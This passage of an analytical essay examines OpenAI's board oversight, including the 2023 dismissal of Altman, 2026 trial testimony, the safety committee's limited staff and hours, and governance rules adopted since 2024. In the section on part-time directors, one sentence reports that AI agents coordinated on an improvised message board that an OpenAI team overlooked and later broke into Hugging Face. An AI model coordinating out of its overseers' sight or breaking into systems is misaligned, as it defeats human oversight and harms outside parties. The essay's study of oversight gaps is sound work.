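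This argument rests partly on the directors' experience. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the board looked to him like "sort of amateur city" when nobody gave him any details about why it had dismissed Altman (Lopatto, 2026). The directors who joined in March 2024 were much more used to board work. Desmond-Hellmann had run the Gates Foundation and sat on Pfizer's board. Seligman had been Sony's general counsel and was on the boards of three other companies, including Paramount Global. Simo was running the grocery delivery company Instacart and sat on Shopify's board. People with this background know what a board normally receives from management, so they are more likely to notice when a regular report is late or unusually thin.

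In March 2024 OpenAI's board also adopted new governance guidelines and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, added committees, and set up an anonymous hotline for staff. The argument is that directors should no longer have to depend on what Altman happens to tell them, because management must report to committees on a schedule and employees have another way to reach the board.

Conflicts of interest are a good test of this, since the old board had such trouble finding out who owned the Startup Fund. OpenAI now has an audit committee that reviews possible conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman. At the trial, Musk's lawyers brought up OpenAI's dealings with the payments company Stripe, the chip maker Cerebras and Helion, all of which Altman has a financial stake in, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

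The committee is a clear improvement on leaving Altman to decide for himself whether he had a conflict, but outsiders cannot easily tell how well it works. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman for a briefing on how OpenAI identifies and prevents conflicts, and for all documents about the audit committee going back to 2015. The request is not evidence that OpenAI's committee has failed, but a committee that reviews only the interests executives disclose could still miss something like the Startup Fund.

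A more basic weakness of the appeal to trust is that a board needs other sources of information mostly for when its trust in management turns out to be misplaced. Directors who get on well with a chief executive will probably hear more from him, but they will also be slower to suspect him and less inclined to look for information elsewhere. Better relations may therefore make it harder to discover anything he would prefer to keep to himself, and the hotline and the committees have to make up for that.

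### What Taylor and Altman said in court

Taylor was OpenAI's first witness at the trial, on May 11, 2026. Toner and McCauley had just told the same jury how badly management used to report to the board. Taylor's testimony, as Lopatto reported it, was mostly about money and ownership rather than how management reports to the board today. He said that OpenAI was "decidedly not profitable", defended the recapitalization as a source of funds for the Foundation's work, and described an attempt by a group led by Musk's company xAI to buy the nonprofit's assets in February 2025. The board rejected the offer because it did not think one person should control the mission.

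This shows that the chair knows the company's finances and that the board can refuse a very large offer, but it is weak evidence of whether managers pass on unwelcome news. Boards hear about financial results more regularly than anything else. The offer came from outside the company and received wide publicity, so Altman could not have hidden it from the directors. He also had no reason to, since he opposed it too.

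Altman testified the next day. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he had misled people in business. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," Altman said, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (2026). Molo pointed out that this did not answer the question, and Altman replied, "I do not think so," according to DW. Molo had cited seven former OpenAI officials who said that Altman was not trustworthy.

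Altman's denial carries some weight because he gave it under oath and under hostile questioning. But it was a general statement about his character, and Toner's complaints concern specific facts that did not reach specific directors. His explanation that he was dismissed because trust broke down closely matches WilmerHale's, and it also leaves open why the trust broke down. Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman and then supported his return, gave an answer much less favorable to him the day before, confirming that he had written a 2023 memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever said he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed, so his support for Altman's return did not retract the memo.

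The jury sided with OpenAI on May 18 after deliberating for less than two hours, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. The jury was deciding Musk's claims about OpenAI's charitable mission, and Altman and Brockman could have won on those even if Altman had told his directors very little.

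## The critics' view that part-time directors without staff cannot know enough

Some critics argue that a few outside directors with other jobs could not oversee a company of OpenAI's size even if its managers held nothing back, because the directors have no staff to read, check and explain what they receive. Toner and the current board disagree about how candid Altman has been with his directors, but these critics think his candor matters less than either side supposes.

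Not For Private Gain has made this case most fully, in two assessments of the recapitalization. Tyler Whitmer and Vivian Dong, of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and Nathan Calvin, of Encode AI, signed both. Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, signed the first. That assessment, *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), called it "unrealistic" to expect part-time directors alone to use the SSC's powers effectively over a company with thousands of employees and rapidly changing technology. The signatories wanted the committee to have full-time staff and consulting experts. Ten months later, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone whose job was to help it oversee the PBC.

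The recapitalization made this gap more serious. The nonprofit used to be responsible for the whole business. Its main power now, apart from choosing the PBC's directors and approving a few major changes, is over safety and security, the most technical part of the company's work. As Not For Private Gain pointed out, OpenAI had not picked the directors with that job in mind.

Candid managers are not enough, because they can only send the directors everything or send them a summary. Part-time directors do not have time to read everything, and a summary depends on what the managers think is important. Honest managers can misjudge that and so fail to pass on a warning. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI team noticed AI agents messaging each other on an improvised message board but did not understand its significance. About two months later, the agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.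 A few analysts working for the board might also have missed the significance, so the example is better evidence against relying on candor than for hiring staff.

### Who works for the directors

The SSC has at least four members. Kolter chairs it, Inside Philanthropy lists D'Angelo and Nakasone as members, and Christiano joined in September 2026. All four have other jobs.

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 reports that the nonprofit had one employee. This was evidently Chris Clark, the treasurer and secretary, since the return lists no one else as paid by the nonprofit itself. The nonprofit paid him $12,933 for ten hours a week, and related OpenAI organizations paid him $166,484 for 30 hours a week. The nonprofit's chief executive was Altman, whom its directors had to supervise at the company. The nonprofit paid outside accountants $75,163 but reported no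 spending on lawyers or consultants.

These zeros do not prove that the directors had no professional help. WilmerHale finished its review for the board's special committee in March 2024, yet the nonprofit reported no legal fees that year. Its 2023 expenses, apart from grants, were $225,134, far too little to pay a large law firm to go through 30,000 documents. One of OpenAI's companies presumably paid the bill, so the board can evidently get expensive outside help without using the nonprofit's own budget.

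The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalization. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) described that month how it was starting to use its new resources. By June it had a chief financial officer, Robert Kaiden, and a director of operations, Jeff Arnold. Jacob Trefethen ran its life sciences grants, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, ran its program on making society more resilient to AI. Anna Makanju led its work helping other nonprofits adopt AI. According to Inside Philanthropy's descriptions of their jobs, none of the five oversees the PBC. Arnold, Zaremba and Makanju had previously worked at OpenAI.

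The Foundation began looking for an executive director in March 2026 and had not appointed one by September, when Not For Private Gain wrote that the vacancy was probably limiting the Foundation's oversight. This is plausible, but filling the post might not help much, because Inside Philanthropy describes the job as running the philanthropy. An executive director busy with Alzheimer's research and grants to community groups would have little time to oversee model releases.

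The Foundation lacks oversight staff even though it can afford them. Its stake in the PBC was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report on its latest tax return, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Most of this is stock that it cannot easily spend, but it awarded about $41 million in grants that year. Ten analysts at $1 million each, a generous figure even for AI specialists, would cost about a quarter as much as those grants.

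A more charitable explanation is that the Foundation is new to having staff and first hired the people it needed to give money away. That would have been a good reason in March 2026, but it became weaker as the year went on and OpenAI's models grew more capable.

### Taylor's description of a grantmaking organization

At the Musk trial in May 2026, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor indicated that it did not. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", not a research one, and said that AI research and safety were the PBC's work.

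Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not think of the Foundation as an overseer. That reads a lot into one answer, because witnesses generally try to answer narrowly. The question was about research, and Taylor's reply was accurate, since the nonprofit does not do safety research and nobody expects it to. Grants also made up 98% of its spending in 2024.

Still, Taylor chairs both boards, and he credited only the PBC with ensuring safety, although the committee that can halt a release belongs to the nonprofit. The Foundation has hired the staff we would expect if its chair saw safety as the company's job and grants as the Foundation's. This hiring is better evidence for the coalition's view than his testimony, which he may have phrased badly, because an organization chooses deliberately which posts to fill.

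Four months later, when it appointed Christiano, the OpenAI Foundation described itself differently, saying that the SSC governs safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI", including the PBC. The Foundation therefore officially regards oversight as part of its job, but it has not publicly assigned any staff to that work.

### How much time a director has

American nonprofits must report how many hours a week each director works. The return for 2024 lists five hours for each of the nine directors then in office. This is clearly a rough estimate, since Taylor, who chaired the board, and Kolter, who chaired the SSC, have the same figure as everyone else. OpenAI's companies paid most of the outside directors between $127,500 and about $144,000 for the year, although the directors were unpaid in 2023. The calculations here use the 2024 figure for hours. The New York Times obtained the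 return for 2025 in December 2026, but the parts of its report that Slashdot quotes cover only assets and grants.

The eight outside directors of 2024 each worked five hours a week, or 260 hours a year. Together they worked 40 hours a week, about as much as one full-time employee. If today's ten outside directors work at the same rate, they have 50 hours a week between them to oversee roughly 4,500 employees. Those employees work about 180,000 hours a week, or 3,600 hours for each hour a director works.

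Only some of that time can go to safety. Directors also deal with the company's finances, executive pay, appointments and plans to sell shares to the public, and the Foundation's directors also consider grants. Suppose a director spends half of the 260 hours on safety, and that two model releases or serious incident reports arrive each month. The director has about five and a half hours for each one, including the board or committee meeting on it. The table shows how this figure changes with other assumptions. The number of matters a year is a guess, because outsiders know little about what reaches the SSC.

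| Share of a director's 260 hours spent on safety | Hours each, with 12 releases or reports a year | With 24 a year | With 52 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Half | 10.8 | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| All | 21.7 | 10.8 | 5.0 |

In five and a half hours, a director can read a good summary, question the managers and discuss the answers. A specialist such as Kolter might also look closely at one or two test results. But directors would not have time to go through the underlying records, talk to the engineers who ran the tests and find out whether the summary left something out.

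The real hours may well be higher, especially for the chair of the SSC and in a crisis. But even if every director worked twice the hours reported on the return, the middle estimate would rise only to about 11 hours, or a day and a half of work. Adding staff would make a much bigger difference. At the reported rate, the SSC's four known members work a combined 1,040 hours a year. Four full-time analysts working 48 weeks would add 7,680 hours, all available for oversight.

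The SSC has exercised some power despite its limited time. Kolter testified that it had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said the company had not resisted. This is good evidence that the committee does not simply approve whatever management sends. But this kind of oversight can be done in a few hours. An attentive reader can notice that a report needs more data, but can seldom spot a problem if nothing in the report points to it.

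### Whether every board has the same problem

An obvious reply is that this is normal. Outside directors of other large companies also have other jobs, work limited hours and rely on management's reports. Delaware law explicitly protects directors who rely on such reports in good faith. The critics' argument would seem to apply equally to the boards of banks and drug companies, and few people conclude that those boards are useless.

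The critics' standard is demanding, as the reply says, but the comparison leaves out the help that other boards get. Independent auditors check a public company's accounts, and regulators examine banks. Regulators also have to approve new drugs, so a drug company's directors do not have to decide for themselves whether a drug is safe enough to sell. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, provides for outside testing, but it is management's own policy. Not For Private Gain notes that the company's newer framework, written to comply with Californian and European law, says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders.

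On safety and security matters, the restructuring agreements require OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission and ignore stockholders' financial interests. The managers whose reports they read run a business that needs to sell its products. In most companies, directors and managers both want the business to make money, so managers can judge reasonably well what the board needs to hear. Their judgment is less reliable when the directors' job is to notice where making money conflicts with safety.

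The comparison with other boards therefore shows that OpenAI's directors can rely on management for most of their work, such as approving budgets or reviewing partnerships, but not that they can do so when deciding whether to halt a release.

### Whether borrowed staff can check their own employer

The Foundation may not need its own employees if it can use the company's. Under the restructuring agreements, the PBC must provide, at no cost, the personnel and resources the Foundation reasonably needs. OpenAI has not published the contract that sets the terms, so some of the PBC's employees may already be helping the SSC without outsiders knowing. Not For Private Gain rates this commitment "potentially noncompliant", but the lack of public evidence of such help only weakly suggests that there is none.

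Borrowed staff would have advantages. An engineer from the PBC knows where the test records are, understands the company's methods and could quickly run another test on an unreleased model. An analyst hired from outside might need months to learn as much, and would still depend on the PBC's engineers to cooperate.

But this engineer's managers decide on promotions and pay, and the engineer probably owns stock that a successful release would make more valuable. In November 2023 the employees' financial interests helped force the board to take Altman back. Even a scrupulous engineer is likely to share the assumptions of the colleagues who wrote the report, and may have worked on it too. Such an engineer can explain the report to the directors very well but is poorly placed to tell them that it is misleading.

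Companies already employ internal auditors to look for their own errors and fraud. This can work reasonably well if the board's audit committee, not management, hires and fires the head of the audit team and sets that person's pay. The SSC could treat borrowed staff the same way. It would need to choose them itself, keep them for a fixed period, meet them without managers in the room and make sure they did not go back to work for someone they had criticized. Borrowed staff could then do much of what the critics want. If management chooses them and can recall them at any time, they will mostly help directors understand what management has already decided to report.

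Management also decides which experts the directors can borrow. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review marking the first anniversary of the restructuring agreements, counts four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years, including the Preparedness team. The head of safety systems announced his departure in July 2026. Many members of the dissolved teams may still be doing similar work at the company, but a committee that depended on one of those teams could lose its main source of advice in a reorganization that had nothing to do with the Foundation.

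### What Paul Christiano adds

Christiano's appointment in September 2026 is the best answer so far to the criticism that the directors lack expertise. He did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers help train it, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. He has also worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on testing the most advanced models and reducing their risks. The OpenAI Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

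He and Kolter can judge a safety report in a way most directors cannot. In five hours, either could probably find more wrong with a weak test than a non-specialist could in fifty. Neither is a director of the PBC, so they also have no duties to its stockholders. Not For Private Gain had asked for a new director with relevant expertise, and few candidates would have much more than he does.

*OpenAI Report Card* suggests that Christiano's appointment was more of a public relations move, since it came during an uproar over safety and about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. The timing does make the appointment look less than voluntary. But OpenAI's motives don't change what Christiano knows, and a company that only wanted good publicity could have chosen someone less likely to cause it trouble.

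The appointment does much less about the shortage of time, because Christiano is keeping his government job and will be another part-time member of the SSC. His recusal there avoids a conflict of interest, but it also keeps him from working on the government's own tests of OpenAI's models, which would have been an excellent check on the company's tests. He said himself that the SSC's responsibility had become "more important and more challenging than ever", which suggests that its members should not be left to do the work alone.

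### The remedies the critics propose

The coalition's main proposal is full-time staff for the SSC. It also wants OpenAI to publish figures on the committee's funding, staffing and access to the company's technology, in a form that outsiders can compare from year to year. Staff would be another filter between the directors and the company, and directors might come to trust them as readily as they now trust management. But directors could at least compare the staff's account with management's, and the two groups would have different reasons for getting things wrong.

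Outside experts are the easiest addition, because the committee could hire them for one difficult decision at a time. The WilmerHale review shows that the board knows how to do this. They are probably better at checking a particular test than at noticing a problem that develops over months, because someone first has to decide to ask them a question. They would complement permanent staff more than replace them.

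The coalition has also asked whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. The directors who sit on both boards may need advice when the two organizations' interests differ. For example, the SSC's right to approve the PBC's actions depends on what counts as a "safety and security" decision, which OpenAI has not defined publicly. A lawyer who works for the PBC has a reason to prefer a narrow definition. The annual training on the directors' separate duties has the same conflict of interest, because the PBC's chief compliance officer helps deliver it.

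A chief executive for the Foundation would give the directors someone who works on its behalf every day. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that Altman should be ineligible, and that the chief executive should be independent of the PBC and know enough about safety and security to help oversee it. That person could hire the analysts, follow up on questions between meetings and hear from employees who are reluctant to contact a director. Running a grantmaking program is a very different job, and few candidates are equally good at both, so the Foundation may need to appoint two people.

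## Whether the 2023 board was misled or failed to ask

When the 2023 board dismissed Altman, it said his lack of candor was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities", as Fan and Nguyen recount in a Harvard law and technology journal. Toner and McCauley still attribute the board's ignorance to that lack of candor. OpenAI's lawyers, in their questions to witnesses, hinted instead that the directors were inexperienced, saw little of the company and did not ask enough. If Altman misled the directors, a more honest chief executive might have been enough to fix the problem, but directors who do not ask questions will know little whoever runs the company.

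Most of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*. Lawyers questioned many of the main figures under oath in 2025, and the jury heard several of them in the spring of 2026, some in person and some on video.

### The memo Sutskever wrote

In the fall of 2023 Sutskever gave the three outside directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, a 52-page memo about Altman. In a deposition on October 1, 2025, he said he had already told them about his concerns and they had asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, though all three might have made it together.

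Sutskever wrote on the first page that Altman consistently lied, undermined his executives and set them against one another. He testified that he wanted the directors to know this and that he thought they should dismiss Altman. He also accused Altman of deceiving executives and directors about OpenAI's safety procedures, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation for The New Yorker.

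Much of what the lawyers asked Sutskever about, though, was how Altman ran the company. In one section Sutskever complained that Altman had told him and his colleague Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. In another he blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting a demand by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, to take over all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, so some of the complaints were years old.

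The New Yorker counted about seventy pages of memos. That count may include a second memo, criticizing Brockman, that Sutskever also sent to the board. Musk's lawyers did not have a copy of it when they questioned Sutskever, and the lawyers in the room argued about whether Musk's lawyers had ever asked for one.

Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to the outside directors because he had been discussing Altman only with them. Sutskever said that if Altman had found out about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak.

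He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* also reports from the trial. He said it had not seemed feasible while most of the directors were obviously friendly with Altman. That changed after several of them left in quick succession.

This complicates the accusation that Altman withheld information from the directors. For much of that year, the chief scientist, who sat on the board, thought Altman should go and apparently did not tell the outside directors. He may have been right that speaking up earlier would have achieved nothing. But his presence on the board did not give the outside directors a second source of information until he chose to speak up.

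### What Sutskever had not checked

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and so did many of the memo's claims. For example, Sutskever wrote that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati had told him this after a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. He also did not ask Brockman before repeating Murati's account of why Brockman had left an earlier employer.

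OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever why he had not talked to the people he named. He said it had not occurred to him. He had fully believed Murati. In the memo, he had suggested that the directors talk to some of his colleagues, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. But he did not know whether anyone had, and had never discussed it with the other directors. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and called secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

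By that standard, the memo was an excellent reason to investigate Altman but a weak basis for dismissing him. The directors had more to go on than the memo, which Toner and McCauley took as confirmation of concerns they already had, according to the summary of the New Yorker investigation. But people are least likely to check a claim that fits what they already believe, and WilmerHale later criticized the board for acting without a full inquiry.

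Sutskever's admissions and finances make him a more believable witness. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, reported from the court documents that Sutskever had $4 billion of vested OpenAI shares in November 2023. Sutskever testified that he still had a stake, that its value had gone up, and that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He now runs a competing company, but he wrote the memo before it existed, when he stood to lose a great deal if OpenAI was harmed.

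### The GPT-4 Turbo dispute

The best-documented accusation in the memo concerns what Altman said about the need for a review of GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. Press reports sometimes confuse this accusation with Microsoft's test in India and the dispute over the three enhancements, which both involved the original GPT-4 and took place about a year earlier, in the winter of 2022.

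According to AI Directory's summary of Murati's testimony, Altman told her that the legal department had excused the model from DSB review, but when she checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, his account did not match Altman's. Some reports do not name the model. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo, and the lawyers who questioned Sutskever and McCauley about the episode called it that too.

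What Altman told the directors is less clear. Piedmont Exedra, citing Toner's testimony, reported that Altman told the board the model did not need a safety review. McCauley agreed in her deposition that he had misrepresented the legal department's advice, but added only that "we saw screenshots to that effect". Sutskever described the episode in his memo as Altman lying to Murati. Altman may have made the claim to both Murati and the board. If he made it only to Murati, he misled an executive, and the directors learned of it from the memo.

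The witnesses also differ on whether the DSB reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. Murati said she made sure that it did. According to Piedmont Exedra's account of Toner's testimony, OpenAI released the model without a review. Sutskever, who had sent the accusation to the board, said in 2025 that he did not know. Perhaps the review took place late, or Toner believed in November 2023 that there had been none and nobody corrected her. Either way, the directors dismissed Altman partly over a safety review without establishing whether it had taken place.

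Altman's known reply is the general denial he gave in court, which does not address what he told Murati. Eddy's questions to Sutskever suggest what a fuller defense might look like. She asked whether Kwon had really been disturbed by his discussions with Altman, and whether Altman had supported or opposed a DSB review. Sutskever could not answer either from firsthand knowledge. She also asked whether he was sure Kwon was general counsel at the time, and he could not remember Kwon's title. If Kwon was not general counsel, Altman might have been relying on another lawyer.

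A misunderstanding is possible even if Altman did talk to Kwon. Lawyers often give qualified answers, such as saying the rules do not strictly require a review but it would be wise to have one. Altman could have remembered the first half and Kwon the second. Murati did not believe Altman was telling the truth, but she could not know what he had understood.

This explanation is harder to accept because this was the second time in about a year that Altman had reportedly given a wrong account of what the DSB had approved or needed to approve. Both errors, if they were errors, made it easier to release something without a full review.

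### McCauley's six incidents

McCauley's deposition puts GPT-4 Turbo in context. In the extracts that Heath published, a lawyer went through six incidents, and McCauley agreed that each had contributed to the decision to dismiss Altman. The table combines her list with other accounts of how the outside directors found out about the incidents.

| Incident | When | How the outside directors found out |
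|---|---|---|
| Altman said the DSB had approved three GPT-4 enhancements | Winter 2022 | Toner asked for the paperwork |
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without DSB approval | Winter 2022 | An employee told one of them |
| OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling them | November 2022 | Twitter, or an employee's question |
| Altman delayed the appointment of an AI safety expert to the board | 2023 | They were part of the discussions |
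| Altman said McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave the board | October 2023 | McCauley knew what she had said |
| Altman said lawyers had excused GPT-4 Turbo from DSB review | Fall 2023 | They saw Murati's screenshots |

Three of the six accusations are that Altman said something false, two are that management left something out, and one is that Altman was obstructive. The outside directors did not learn of any of them from a management report.

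The list is weaker evidence because McCauley mostly just answered "yes" rather than volunteering it. The parts of her deposition that the jury saw were in her own words but more general. She described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behavior, and said "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra. She had also heard that other people at OpenAI were copying his dishonesty. If so, the board could not have reliably checked what Altman said by asking other managers.

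McCauley can vouch for one incident without relying on Murati, because she knows whether she said that Toner should leave. This incident is one of the least relevant to what the directors knew about OpenAI's work. But if Altman was willing to invent a director's opinion when talking to other directors, who could easily ask her about it, he was probably willing to be inaccurate about matters they could not check.

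### Zilis as witness and director

Zilis's testimony supports the former directors mainly on the ChatGPT launch. When asked whether she had raised concerns about Altman internally, she said there had been "a couple of instances", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She left the board before Sutskever wrote his memo, so her testimony does little to settle the GPT-4 Turbo dispute.

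She had also not told the board that Musk was the father of her twins, born in 2021 when she was already a director. She and Musk had agreed to keep this confidential, and she told Altman and Brockman only in July 2022, after a news outlet said it was about to publish the story. The board then considered whether she should remain a director and let her stay.

Before she became a director, she had asked Musk whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI's other founders to keep information flowing, and he said she should. She testified that once she was on the board, she did not discuss her OpenAI work with him. Even so, for about a year the other directors did not know about a conflict they would certainly have wanted to discuss. They depended on one another's candor as well as Altman's, and the press again revealed the matter.

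### Schizer's opinion and the verdict

David Schizer, the nonprofit governance expert, also testified about GPT-4 Turbo. He had never been an expert witness before, and he estimated that Musk's lawyers had paid him between $300,000 and $375,000 so far. He said a board cannot accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely saying that none was required, even if the model turns out to be safe. Molo had asked him to assume, among other things, that OpenAI released the model without a review, which contradicts Murati. His opinion about the missing review is therefore worth little unless she is wrong, though a false statement about legal advice would be serious either way.

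Schizer's standard is demanding for directors too, because he said a board should not tolerate incomplete or unreliable information. The outside directors of 2023 complained about the ChatGPT launch and caught Altman's error about the GPT-4 enhancements many months before they acted. By that standard, they tolerated the problem for too long.

On May 18, 2026, the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU reported. Those claims were about OpenAI's charitable mission, and neither the judge nor the jury decided whether Altman had been candid with his board. The verdict was not a finding that Altman is honest, even though the judge had said that the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026).

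### The case that Altman misled the directors

Murati, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Zilis all testified to problems with Altman's candor. They are unlikely to have coordinated their stories, because they took different sides over the dismissal. Sutskever changed his mind about it, and Murati pressed the directors to justify it more fully. Murati and Sutskever have since founded AI companies, which gives them a commercial reason to want OpenAI weakened, but the screenshots date from 2023, before either company existed.

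The five witnesses' accounts are not all independent. On GPT-4 Turbo, Sutskever got his information from Murati, and McCauley relied on screenshots that had also come from her. Toner may have heard Altman's claim directly, but the reason to doubt it is Murati's conversation with Kwon. If Murati misunderstood that conversation, most of the accusation fails.

On other matters, the witnesses have separate knowledge. Sutskever says Altman told him and Pachocki conflicting things. Toner saw the DSB's paperwork on the enhancements, and McCauley knew what she herself had said about Toner. Each account could have an innocent explanation, but they come from different people, concern different subjects and all involve Altman saying something untrue. He therefore probably misled the directors at least some of the time, whether or not he did so about GPT-4 Turbo.

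### The case that they failed to ask

Toner's remark that she was used to the board being uninformed was a criticism of Altman, but it was also an admission that she had noticed the problem and put up with it. The launch of ChatGPT gave the outside directors a good reason to insist on regular reports about releases. When Toner discovered the error about the GPT-4 enhancements, they had an equally good reason to ask the DSB to send them its decisions directly. No account of the testimony describes either arrangement.

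The outside directors also had enough votes to impose a reporting rule on management. They were in the majority until Hurd left in July 2023, more than seven months after the ChatGPT launch. Some of them were friendly with Altman, so a proposal that looked like an attack on him might have failed. But a request to receive a safety committee's decisions is hard to oppose openly, and Toner had not needed a vote to ask for the paperwork.

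When directors did ask, they often learned something. According to Toner's deposition, other founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the Startup Fund worked, which he evidently could not explain. He emailed the board and perhaps some executives, and the directors learned from the replies who owned the fund. OpenAI had announced the fund two years earlier, and any director could have sent that email then.

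Altman did share some information with the board. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 to the board in the summer of 2022, well before the public heard of it. Altman also told directors that he wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd's campaign while expecting Hurd to rejoin the board. It was a terrible idea, and Toner took it as a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence", but Altman dropped it after she, D'Angelo and McCauley said it was inappropriate.

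Eddy also tried to show that the directors had little contact with the company. Sutskever told her that he had not interacted with Toner or McCauley very often in 2023, that he saw McCauley at the office about as often as there were board meetings, and that he did not think Toner had come to every meeting in person. This is weak evidence of neglect, because people can attend by video and outside directors are not expected to work in the office. Sutskever's statement that the board had rushed Altman's removal because it was inexperienced was more damaging.

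The best defense of the directors is that asking questions could put a director's seat at risk. Toner testified that D'Angelo became much more engaged after he saw GPT-4. In April 2023 Altman told the board by email that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, because a product from his company, Quora, used language models from several companies. According to Toner, the directors had earlier agreed that only close involvement with a company training competing models would disqualify someone, and Quora trained none. When she pointed this out, Brockman gave a different reason for removing D'Angelo. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to get rid of a director who had been governing more actively.

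That is only her interpretation, and it was legitimate to worry that Quora was both a customer and a partial competitor of OpenAI. But a director who sees a colleague's seat threatened soon after that colleague starts to take more interest may well ask fewer questions.

The outside directors also considered adding an AI safety expert to the board, and discussed Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, who joined three years later. Toner agreed that Altman had dragged his feet, and said he generally proposed people with a more commercial background. An expert would have been better at judging safety reports, but only if the board received them.

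### Why both explanations can be true

Both explanations can be true. A chief executive can mislead a board much more easily if the board has no other regular source of information, and directors who believe a reassuring answer have less reason to look for one. The outside directors can be at fault for not setting up a better system even if Altman took advantage of its absence.

If the DSB had sent its decisions straight to the board from the start, the directors could have seen that it had approved one enhancement, not three. They would probably have noticed that Microsoft was testing a model in India without the DSB's approval, and they would have known whether the DSB had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. This simple arrangement could have dealt with half of McCauley's incidents even if Altman had been no more honest. It would not have helped with the delay in appointing a safety expert or with what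 Altman said about McCauley, and it might have missed the ChatGPT launch, since the underlying model was already available.

Sutskever and Murati privately gave the directors the facts that led to Altman's dismissal. Both had reason to fear him. Sutskever thought Altman would shut the discussions down, and one section of the memo accused Altman of subtly retaliating against Murati after she gave him critical feedback. The three outside directors also needed Sutskever's vote, the fourth on a board of six, to dismiss Altman. If Sutskever had stayed loyal to Altman or kept quiet, they might have remained unable to act decisively on the separate episodes they knew about.

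Secrecy made it safe for executives to talk, but it also made their claims hard to check. The directors could have called Kwon or Lightcap to clear up some of the claims, but either might have told Altman. After the dismissal, the directors could not easily show employees the evidence without exposing the people who had provided it. Sutskever had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way, but hundreds threatened to leave. Murati, whose screenshots filled the memo, was among those demanding a better explanation. If the directors had found the same problems in the DSB's records, they could have questioned Altman openly and shown the staff what they had found.

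## Whether the rules added since 2024 bring unwelcome news to the board

In 2023, much of the evidence the outside directors used to dismiss Altman came from two executives who chose to give it to them in secret. The rules OpenAI has adopted since then should make it take less nerve to bring the board bad news. A good test of these rules is a case like the GPT-4 Turbo dispute. An engineer believes a new model skipped its safety review, and the chief executive says it did not need one. The engineer may be mistaken, but the directors can settle the question only if they hear about it, preferably before the model's release.

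### What the board announced in March 2024

OpenAI used four short items to announce its governance guidelines, stronger conflict-of-interest policy, anonymous hotline and new board committees. The Express Tribune said the board gave few details, and OpenAI has added few since.

Corporate governance guidelines are the rules a board sets for its own work. At large listed companies, they usually let outside directors put matters on the agenda, meet without managers present, speak to employees and hire their own advisers. Any of these rights could help in the engineer's case. For instance, a director who regularly talked to safety staff without managers present might hear about the skipped review. OpenAI does not appear to have published its guidelines, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include any of these rights or which reports management has to send. However, the California Attorney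 General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), one of the restructuring agreements, requires the PBC to get the Foundation's written approval before amending its guidelines.

OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy either, as Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026, though its rules for staff invite employees to report self-dealing and undisclosed relationships. This is an improvement on the days of the Startup Fund. Someone who knew who owned the fund could now report it, so the directors would not depend entirely on executives declaring their own interests. But the policy would not help the engineer unless the chief executive had a personal stake in the release.

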